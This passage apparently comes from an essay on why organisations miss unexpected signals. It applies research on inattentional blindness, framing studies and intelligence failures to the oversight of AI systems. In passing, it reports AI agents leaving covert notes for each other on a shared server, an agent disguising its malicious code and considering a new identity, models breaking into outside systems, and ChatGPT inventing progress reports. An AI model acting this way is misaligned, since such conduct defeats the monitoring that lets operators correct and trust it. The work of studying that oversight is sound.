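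None of the untrained people who did the same task noticed the gorilla, so expertise may have helped a little. But expertise can also make people miss more. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports an experiment in which fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. The paper presents this as a sign of skill, because analysts learn to ignore what is irrelevant to the match.

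It is debatable whether the radiologists made a mistake by missing the gorilla, since it had no bearing on the patient's lungs. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers on the subject, and some of them avoided this problem by using medical findings, such as a large breast mass. In one, published in 2021, Lauren Williams, Drew and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to check scans for lung cancer, and 66 per cent missed a breast mass about nine centimetres across. When the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3 per cent missed it. They did not assign radiologists to the two instructions at random, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

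This is the best experimental evidence that a narrow task can make a competent person miss an important finding. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell people to look more widely, although this may work less well for AI. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect incidental findings, meaning those outside the target of the search. A radiologist told to look more widely therefore has a mental list of diseases to check for. In May 2026, probably nobody at OpenAI had a list that included agents leaving each other notes on the package server. Even in medicine, a wider search has drawbacks, because many incidental findings need no treatment and telling patients about them causes needless worry and further tests.

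### One set of documents, three supposed authors

All these experiments changed the task or how an object was used. Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at the consultancy BCG tested the word "tool" itself by changing only the description of who had drafted a document (*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

They first surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Twenty-three per cent said that their organisation already listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow. About a week later the researchers invited the managers to review five budget documents or job descriptions with planted errors, and gave them 20 minutes. The final analysis covers 813 managers, whom the researchers had assigned at random to one of three introductions:

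- The manager had drafted the documents with an AI tool.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.

Wiles and colleagues scored each review with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, and recall, *R*, is the share of the errors that the manager flagged. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high. Managers in the tool group caught about 41 per cent of the errors on average, and about 70 per cent of their flags were right.

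The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when the introduction mentioned an AI employee instead of an AI tool.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the organisation's chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
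| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Across all managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. The label may still have had an effect, but the results make an average change of more than about four points in either direction in the F1 score unlikely.

Managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the org chart caught fewer errors in documents when they thought an AI employee had written them. The share of errors they caught fell by about 7 points from 37 per cent, and their F1 score fell by about 0.07 from 0.44, or 16 per cent. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper, in which the F1 score fell by 17 per cent and the average effect was again not significant.

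The tool group checked better in this subgroup and about equally well elsewhere, which counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that calling a system a tool makes people less watchful. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the result in terms of who people hold responsible. A person who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who starts calling the spreadsheet Steve may come to think that Steve made it. This supports an older argument for the tool frame, that it keeps responsibility with people.

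Wiles also says that managers in the employee group were "kicking it down the road" when they asked for another reviewer, but they may have asked because they knew they had checked the work badly. Under the experiment's payment rules, a manager who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Most managers probably caught fewer than half, so asking was usually the right choice. In the subgroup, the employee label made these decisions more accurate by the researchers' own measure.

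### How far to trust the subgroup

The result for organisations with AI agents is based on a small sample. Only 713 managers have an F1 score, and if 23 per cent of them belonged to the subgroup, about 55 people in it saw each of the three introductions. Given the published standard errors, the true fall could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 13 points. The shift in responsibility is even less certain, because the difference between the two kinds of organisation is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

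Researchers who divide their subjects in enough ways will eventually find an effect in some group by chance. Wiles and colleagues had a theoretical reason for this division, namely that "AI employee" means more to people who already work with one, and they asked about the charts before the experiment. They also divided managers by daily AI use, firm size and whether they worked in technology, and found no similar pattern. But the study's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), doesn't mention the charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that this was not the primary division the researchers had registered. The finding is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more such managers.

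The organisations that put AI agents on their charts were not selected at random. They tend to be larger, and their managers tend to be more junior. These organisations are also more likely than others to describe AI as a tool (76 per cent against 56) and as a teammate (51 against 24). Many people evidently hear both words at work, so operators may not have a single frame that a researcher could discover by asking them.

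The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it would be sensible to check a new tool more carefully. However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup checked Alex's work no less well than the tool's, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. About a quarter of the tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, which would have made any effect of the label look smaller.

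Three of the four authors work for BCG, which advises companies on adopting AI and so has a commercial interest in the advice that follows from the study. The paper plainly reports that there was no average effect. But BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when AI was framed as an employee, without mentioning that this happened only in a subgroup. A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues for the firm's research institute also leaves this out. Krass explains that the effect was limited to a subgroup in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

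### Other experiments on wording

Grammar can have a similar effect to a job title, at least on some readers. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the chatbot, its maker and the patients were.

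The chatbot's average rating was almost the same in both versions, at 49.9 and 49.1. But students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when it was the subject of the sentence, while more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor think that inexperienced people have no clear idea of how AI works, so they adopt whatever idea the wording suggests. They describe two earlier studies that fit this. Factory workers thought a robot more humanlike when they read that "Paul waits patiently" through the lunch break than when they read that the machine was in idle mode, but a later study with technology students found no such difference.

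In both main experiments, the wording had little effect on average but seemed to affect one group more. The subgroup results are hard to reconcile because experience made students less susceptible to the label, whereas the managers who responded to it worked in organisations that used AI more than most. Knowing how a system works and being used to having it as a colleague may have opposite effects, or one of the subgroup results may be due to chance.

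In a more recent set of experiments, Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues asked supervisors whether they trusted an employee's report. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI*, employees had a 68 per cent chance of being trusted if they had not used AI and a 24 per cent chance if they had. This effect is far larger than either of the others, perhaps because the supervisors learned something about how the employee had worked, not just a new name for the same thing. But the supervisors were deciding whether to trust the report, not checking it for errors, and people do not always check more carefully when they trust less.

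### Why an error is easier to look for than an ability

Wiles's study measured whether managers found the kind of error they were looking for. A budget has to add up, so a manager who finds a wrong total knows at once that it is wrong. The hypothesis about AI tools concerns things that nobody has asked the reviewer to find, which are more like the gorilla in the lung scans than the nodules.

An unexpected ability may produce no errors. The note on overdue rents at the hypothetical letting firm was correct, so checking its figures more carefully would only have made a manager more confident in it.

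If the tool label makes people feel responsible for the output, they may concentrate harder on checking it and have less attention left for anything else, just as people with a harder counting task were less likely to see the gorilla. The label could then help them catch errors but make them more likely to miss new abilities. Nobody has tested this. This version of the hypothesis is more complicated than the one Wiles's results count against, and it was partly made to fit those results.

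### The experiment nobody has run

In a direct test, people who run AI systems would review records of an assistant's work, including its commands, logins and finished documents. Most records would be routine. Some would contain an ordinary error, and a few would show the assistant successfully doing something outside its stated function, such as using a password it had found or leaving a file for another copy of itself. The researchers would randomly divide the reviewers into three groups, telling one that the assistant was a tool and another that it was an agent, and giving the third only a product name. The descriptions would otherwise be identical, including the details of how long the reviewer had used the system and who was responsible for its work.

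Planting such things in written records is practical. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. An AI version would also need records with harmless oddities, to test whether a label that makes people notice more abilities also makes them raise more false alarms.

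The reviewers should say what they noticed, what they thought it was and what they would do about it, in that order, because a single question about whether to report the record would mix up three of the four steps between a signal and a response. If the hypothesis is right, the tool group will catch at least as many errors as the others but notice fewer of the new abilities, or more often attribute them to a fault. If all three groups miss the same number of new abilities, the label is not the cause. The researchers would need about 160 people in each group, fewer than Wiles and colleagues had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30 and 45 per cent noticing.

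The same experiment could test the instruction separately. Half of each group would be told to check the assistant's work for mistakes, and the other half to report anything it had done that its stated function did not require. Williams's results with radiologists suggest that changing the instruction could matter much more than changing the label, and an employer can do it without deciding what kind of thing an AI system is. The pressure at OpenAI in June 2026, when reporting a problem could have meant stopping a test that the company wanted finished, would be the hardest thing to reproduce. Reviewers in an experiment lose nothing by raising an alarm, so they would probably do it more often than staff do.

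## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The argument about operators rests mainly on case histories, because nobody has yet run the experiment that isolates the effect of the word "tool". The table compares ten cases. "Category in force" means the expectation people used to interpret the evidence. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it is partly inferred from what staff did, because neither company has published much about what its staff were thinking. The delay is the time from the first recorded signal until somebody recognised it and could act, or until the attack came.

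| Case | Category in force | First recorded signal | Step that failed | Delay | Who finally noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | Torpedoes need 75 feet of water | Attack at Dakar in 42 feet, July 1940 | Noticing, then response | 17 months | Nobody before the attack |
| Israel, 1973 | Egypt will not fight without more aircraft | A lieutenant's documents, 1 October | Interpretation | 5 days | The head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, from an Egyptian source hours before the war |
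| Israel, 2023 | Hamas can raid but not invade | Outline of the plan, 2018 | Interpretation | About 5 years | A few analysts; commanders only when Hamas attacked |
| Injured infants | Odd fractures mean disease or a missed accident | Caffey's paper, 1946 | Interpretation, later response | 16 years | Kempe and four colleagues |
| Drug-design software | An aid to medicine | None until somebody asked | Recording | Unknown | Its makers, after a conference invitation |
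| Step-by-step prompts | Models learn from worked examples | Users' informal experiments with GPT-3 | Noticing | Up to 2 years | Academics, 2022 |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | A good update is one that users like | Testers' unease before release, April 2025 | Interpretation and response | Days | Users |
| OpenAI's message board | Each run is a separate test | An agent's note, 12 May 2026 | Interpretation and response | 10 weeks | Security staff, after an alert on 19 July |
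| AISI's test | Internet access is an acceptable risk | Unsanctioned actions from 25 July 2026 | Noticing | 3 days | Security staff, after an alert |
| Anthropic's tests | Nothing in the test is real | A break-in in January 2026 | Noticing | Up to 7 months | Staff searching old records |

"Tool" describes the category well in only one row, the drug-design software. Most of the others are narrower, such as a depth of water, a number of aircraft, or a belief that two tests cannot affect each other. The last column shows that general security alarms, not test scores, led staff to the problem at OpenAI and AISI.

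### What recurs

Signals were easiest to miss when they looked like things staff saw in their ordinary work. An army on exercise moves troops to the front, an agent taking a hacking test scans ports, and infants with bone disease have fractures. In each case, staff had a ready explanation that was usually right. They needed a check whose result would be different if that explanation were wrong, and sometimes an easy one was available. The Detroit doctors checked whether new fractures appeared away from home. OpenAI's on-call staff could have counted how many runs had read the messages.

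Several organisations also set a limit and then stopped testing it. The US Navy assumed that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water, Israel's Southern Command expected at most several dozen attackers, and AISI judged that internet access was safe enough. An exact limit is useful because evidence can refute it, but correcting the limit does not correct decisions already based on it. The Navy withdrew the 75-foot rule in June 1941 but did not change its view of torpedo nets.

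In other cases people had a way to find out and did not use it. Israel switched off its listening devices, OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests that mattered, and Anthropic had the evidence in its files. Looking always takes computing power or staff time, or risks exposing a source, and people weigh this against how likely they think the danger is. If they think it is unlikely, they are therefore less inclined to do the search that might correct them. This is probably the most important way that mistaken expectations persist, and it can happen without anyone being stubborn.

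Finally, some people knew and either did not tell those who could act or told them without result. OpenAI's leaders rebuilt a server without hearing of the message board on it, and Herzi Halevi became Israel's chief of staff without hearing of Jericho Wall. Secrecy, rank and overwork can explain this as well as a frame can.

### Enemies, infants and software

Japan, Egypt and Hamas worked hard to conceal what they could do. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, describes intelligence as "a game between hiders and finders" in which the hiders usually have the easier job. In the infant cases, some of the parents hid information, but nothing concealed the evidence in the bones. Neither the drug-design software nor GPT-3 had any means of concealing its capabilities, so their makers had less excuse than the Navy for missing them.

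The agents of 2026 fall in between. Many described what they were doing in their reasoning, which anybody with access could have read. But when somebody publicly challenged the malicious code that one agent had submitted during AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. An operator can't assume that future systems will be as open as GPT-3 was.

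AI operators can also rerun a situation with one detail changed, an advantage that Israeli officers watching Egypt mass its army in 1973 did not have. Anthropic did this with Claude, and the results overturned the company's first explanation. But rerunning does not help an operator who has not yet noticed anything odd, and it answers only the questions someone thinks to ask.

The cases also differ in whether anybody had a signal to misread. OpenAI's alarm worked on 27 June, but the people who investigated it drew the wrong conclusion. Anthropic missed the January break-in for seven months because nobody had looked. When people misinterpret a signal, they often leave a record, such as an email that calls a scenario imaginary, which a historian can use to check whether an expectation caused the error. When nobody has built a monitor, there is no such record to show whether staff thought it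 unnecessary because of what they believed about the system or had no time to build it.

### Knowing how it ended

Readers of these histories already know which signals were real. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing the outcome affects judgment. A medical journal later reprinted the paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the work.

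Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome, and four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons, the group told that an outcome had occurred rated it more likely than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 points on average.

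Students also differed on which facts mattered, depending on who they thought had won. On a seven-point scale of relevance, those who thought the British had won gave an average of 5.8 to the statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the result, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Later attempts to repeat his work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from a project that tracks replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 people and two failures, from 2024 and 2025.

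On average, hearing of an outcome about doubled the odds Fischhoff's students gave it, and the biggest effect multiplied them by 3.5. Suppose the evidence in September 2023 had justified a 10 per cent chance of an invasion from Gaza. A bias of average size would make that look like 18 per cent afterwards, and the largest would make it look like 28 per cent, so neither bias would make a remote danger look obvious. Historians may do worse than the students, though, because they have years to find facts that fit the outcome.

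The table is open to the same bias, because whoever chose each "first signal" already knew the outcome. Starting the Pearl Harbor count with the Navy's letter of June 1941 instead of Dakar reduces the delay from 17 months to under six. Starting the 1973 count with the missiles that foiled Israeli sorties in 1970 increases it from five days to three years.

Documents written at the time are the best protection against hindsight. Admiral Ingersoll's letter and the Israeli analyst's emails of 2023 have dates and exact wording, so hindsight can't have shaped them, although it explains why we read those emails and not others. The evidence in OpenAI's case is weaker than it looks, because the statement that responders on 27 June found an "improvised message board" comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August, when everybody knew what the messages had led to. The responders may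 have written something much vaguer, such as that agents were leaving files on a package server. The same report says that early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", but outsiders can't judge how much hindsight helped without the original notes.

### Betts on inevitable failure

Even an unbiased historian might be wrong to look for a preventable cause. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent failures of strategic intelligence, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms decay. He attributed major failures mostly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less to analysts overlooking data. He thought the usual remedies, including the devil's advocate, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while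 solving old ones.

Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues brought him predictions of war, and every year he denied them. He reputedly said, "I was only wrong twice." At one forecast a year, he was right about 96 per cent of the time, so an organisation that judges its experts by how often they are right would promote him, even though he missed both world wars.

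Raising an alarm can also hurt the person who raises it. Israel's command thought war more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. When no war came in May, according to an account the historian Michael Handel gave Betts, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. This makes his failure to recommend a call-up of reserves in October, for which the Agranat Commission blamed him, easier to excuse. He may even have been right in May. Betts cites Avi Shlaim, who also studied the 1973 war, as pointing out that an attacker who sees he has lost surprise may call off the attack, making a correct warning look false.

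Betts's argument weakens hopes of a cure more than it weakens the hypothesis about frames. Even if every organisation is bound to miss some things, its expectations could well determine which ones. But he gives good reasons to doubt that a better frame would have saved most of these organisations. The two OpenAI employees who say they warned executives about poor monitoring understood the problem. By their account, the executives heard a correct warning and went ahead anyway, as Betts would expect.

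His point about ambiguity applies less to AI, because an operator can often remove the ambiguity with another run. Nobody can repeat the event in his field, so his pessimism does not fully carry over to AI.

### The warnings that came to nothing

Case histories of failure leave out the cases that didn't end in failure, and being careful about hindsight can't correct for that. The intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that "a non-event attracts no attention", so a warning that helped avert a disaster may go unnoticed even inside the government. Similarly, no one writes the history of an odd report that an officer ignored and that turned out to mean nothing.

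Suppose a security team sees 1,000 oddities a year, of which ten are serious. It dismisses 95 per cent of the harmless ones and half of the serious ones. It therefore pursues about 55 reports and catches five serious problems, which is a respectable result. A historian who later studies the team will find five serious warnings that it explained away, and can easily blame its assumptions for the misses.

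Jervis argues that a study of failures alone cannot test a causal claim, because the supposed cause may have been just as common in the successes. Most operators who think of their systems as tools may, for example, notice new abilities promptly. He allows that comparisons within a single case can still make a cause plausible, and several of these cases permit one. In July 2023 the Israeli analyst and her superior considered the same exercise and the same plan. She thought the exercise was preparation for carrying out the plan, and he thought that scenario was imaginary, so the evidence alone can't explain their disagreement.

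Different expectations are the natural explanation, but the two also had different jobs. She risked little by being wrong, while he would have had to answer for alarming the army over nothing, possibly for the third or fourth time. People who are blamed for false alarms can reasonably ask for more evidence, and to an outside observer this caution looks the same as the effect of a frame.

AI companies could fill part of the gap, because they keep records of runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for serious incidents and found four. Historians of intelligence never have that kind of denominator. But the search counted what the models did, not how often staff saw something odd and rightly let it go. To count those cases, somebody would need to review the alerts that staff had closed as harmless.

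### The aluminium tubes

A frame can also make people see an ability that isn't there. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably had stocks of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no substantial stockpiles. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report on the error, traces it partly to an earlier underestimate. In November 1990 the agencies had thought an Iraqi bomb unlikely before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that the nuclear programme had been far more advanced than they had believed. By 2002 analysts feared another such surprise.

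The commission criticized intelligence analysts because their hypothesis that Iraq still had hidden weapons "hardened into a presumption". As a result, they wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons and took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. The commission did not blame them for starting from that hypothesis.

The main evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the agencies learned of in 2001. They got samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the Army's experts on conventional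 weapons judged them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. Each group of specialists thought the tubes wrong for the use it knew best, as one might expect of people who know how such things ought to be made, and so each group's judgement favoured the use it knew less about.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a likely "cover story". Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement was not evidence either way. The tubes' match with the rockets Iraq had declared was much better evidence, because it was expected if Iraq was telling the truth and would have been an odd coincidence otherwise. The estimate treated the high price Iraq had agreed to pay as a sign of the tubes' importance, but Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* reports that the Department of Energy had already asked an American manufacturer for a quote and received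 a higher one.

It was still unclear why rockets would need such exact tubes, and an analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed the reason. The investigators eventually found that Iraqi engineers, short of time and working under a demanding boss, had tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate, and that some had done it to look effective.

Sources differ on how far better analysis would have helped. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information available at the time indicated the tubes were for rockets. Jervis thinks that careful analysts would have been less certain about Iraq's weapons but would not have reached a fundamentally different conclusion. Both can be right, since the committee was writing about the tubes and Jervis about the whole estimate. The Department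 of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still believed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The Iraq estimate strengthens one part of the case about frames, because it shows people explaining away awkward evidence to sustain alarm as readily as others did to sustain calm. It also weakens the obvious advice to expect hidden abilities, because the agencies had learned to do that from 1991 and made a different error. They agreed that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded from this that Iraq was building centrifuges. An AI operator who has just lived through an incident could make the same jump, from a test showing that a model can deceive its monitors to a belief that it is doing so.

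### Which parts of the hypothesis hold

The cases give fairly good support to the claim that expectations about what something can do narrow what people measure, mainly through Israel's concentration on Hamas's rockets and the drug company's failure to consider poisons. Dated documents also give good support to the claim that people explain away what doesn't fit. The best examples are the 2023 emails, where people underestimated a threat, and the dispute over the tubes, where they overestimated one.

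The cases give little support to the idea that operators miss new capabilities because they think of the systems as tools. That explanation fits the drug company well and OpenAI's flattering update partly. It doesn't fit the tests of 2026, in which three organisations treated their models as capable hackers and were surprised anyway. They made mistakes in the set-up, and staff who had called the models agents in every document could have made the same ones.

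## Which organisational practices bring unexpected abilities to light

Operators therefore need practices that work whatever they believe about a system. Intelligence services, airlines and hospitals have tried many, and researchers have tested a few. The tests typically measured outcomes such as whether analysts solved a puzzle or how many solutions students proposed. Hardly any measured whether people found a new ability in a machine, so the results apply to AI mostly by analogy.

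### Assigned dissent and the real kind

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a group's view. The role takes one person's time and is meant to make the others reconsider how they interpret the evidence. The unit that Israel created for this after 1973 did not prevent the surprise attack of 2023, but that failure alone is not a fair test of the unit, because nobody has published a count of the estimates it corrected over fifty years.

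A unit with a duty to object may dispute correct estimates as readily as wrong ones. If it does, a commander learns nothing from the objection itself and can only judge the argument behind it. The Unit 8200 analyst who warned about Hamas's exercise in July 2023 had no such duty and would probably not have objected if she had seen nothing unusual, so her objection was some evidence in itself.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent in an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant took a position on a compensation case and then read three other people's views, which the researchers had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award, sometimes out of conviction and sometimes because the experimenter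 had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments, but participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter led to better results than a devil's advocate, whether or not participants knew what the advocate really believed. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. She also says one challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others by breaking a majority's unanimity, so an assigned advocate may still be better than nobody.

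Stone, Sivitanides and Magro report a more favourable result in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which somebody builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Among 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

Managers cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but they can find out who already disagrees. This helps only if they act on what they hear, which the Israeli analyst's superior did not do.

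### Scoring rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. The analyst lists every explanation in a grid against the evidence, marks whether each item of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and discards items that fit all the explanations equally well. The analyst then picks the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour.

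Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them first had half a day's training in this technique. Everyone then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures for how common each trait was in each tribe. Thirty-six per cent of the trained analysts chose the most probable tribe, compared with 33 per cent of the others and the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With so few people, the true effect of the training could be anywhere from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29.

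The training changed how analysts worked. Trained analysts were far more likely than untrained ones to consider how informative each item was (80 per cent against 32) and to check how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions (60 per cent against 4). But only 20 per cent of the trained analysts followed the central rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. More than a third of them also reached a conclusion that did not match their own grid. The researchers found no such mismatch among the untrained analysts in the cases they could check.

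ACH does not account for how common each possibility was to begin with. The evidence made two of the tribes, the Conda and the Acanda, each about one and a half times as likely as before, but the Conda remained much more likely because they made up 30 per cent of the population and the Acanda 5 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the trained analysts used the population figures, compared with 52 per cent of the others.

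The intelligence researcher Martha Whitesmith tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in a 2019 study and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the tendency to judge evidence by the order in which it arrives.

Real cases are harder than the tribes task because nobody gives the analyst a complete list of explanations. The IT administrator at the hypothetical letting firm would have listed the bookkeeper, a colleague and an intruder. All three were wrong, and ACH would only have helped her choose among them. It might be simpler and more effective to ask analysts to imagine how they would have reacted if a piece of awkward evidence had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues cite an older finding that people who do this are less inclined to discount such evidence.

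### Imagining the surprise beforehand

A premortem could give the administrator a longer list. Gary Klein, the psychologist behind the data-frame theory, proposed that a team about to start a project should assume the project has already failed, and each member should write down why. An AI team could assume that its assistant has done something nobody thought possible, and write down what it was. The exercise takes perhaps an hour and might help people notice what they would otherwise ignore.

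The evidence usually cited for the premortem is a misreported study. Klein wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2007 that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. The 1989 study he relied on, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, found that people gave longer explanations for events when they took them as certain, but it did not measure whether the reasons were correct. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. A longer list may contain more false reasons as well as more true ones.

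Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than a general critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the plan's real flaws.

The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, wanted to make imagination routine. Its 2004 report describes four steps shared by the warning methods developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how somebody could launch a surprise attack, work out which signs would point to the most dangerous possibilities, and collect intelligence on those signs where they can. The government then prepares defences that would stop the attack or at least give earlier warning of it.

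At OpenAI, the first step might have produced the idea that agents could leave one another notes on a shared server. Such notes would have appeared in Artifactory as files that were not software packages, and a nightly report of such files would have included them. Giving each agent a separate login would have been a simple defence. These ideas are easy to list in hindsight, but a list written in April 2026 would have contained hundreds of other possibilities, each needing somebody's time.

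The commission did not test the four steps. It argued that before 2001 the old methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". American air defence planners had imagined part of the attack. They had held exercises in which hijackers used an airliner as a weapon, but assumed that the aircraft would come from abroad.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people judge an event more likely when they consider its particular forms one by one. An organisation that spends a week imagining in detail what its model might do could therefore come to believe that the model does it, much as the American agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons capabilities.

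### Looking without a list

Red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, usually starts from a list of known dangers. In open-ended red teaming, the testers have time and tools but no list. Something similar happened by accident when a conference invitation led Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to test its own software, and when people played with GPT-3 in 2020. Open-ended red teaming can produce new signs of unexpected abilities, while the other practices mostly work with signs that already exist.

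In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a fairly direct test of open-ended investigation. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that didn't know about the objective then looked for anything concerning. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. The researchers planted a tendency rather than an ability, and four teams is a small sample, but the result suggests that investigators' access to a model matters as well as their freedom to explore it.

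Customers use a system in more ways than any test team does, and some of them complain. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood dropped, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI included only conversations whose users had allowed this, and did not tell the models which faults to expect. Conversations with such a drop were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. In one, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and had given delivery times and invented progress.

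The method finds failures that annoy people, so it may miss an unexpected ability that delights them, as the table of overdue rents delighted the director at the letting firm. To find abilities, operators would have to look for surprise instead, for example by occasionally asking users whether the assistant had done something they did not know it could do.

A channel for outsiders to report what they notice is also useful, because some effects appear only on their computers. It costs little to run, but it depends on outsiders noticing something and knowing whom to tell. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the intrusions.

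### Organisations that rarely fail

In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe try to explain how some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They drew on studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear power stations and air traffic control. By their account, people in these organisations worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, stay in touch with front-line work, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank.

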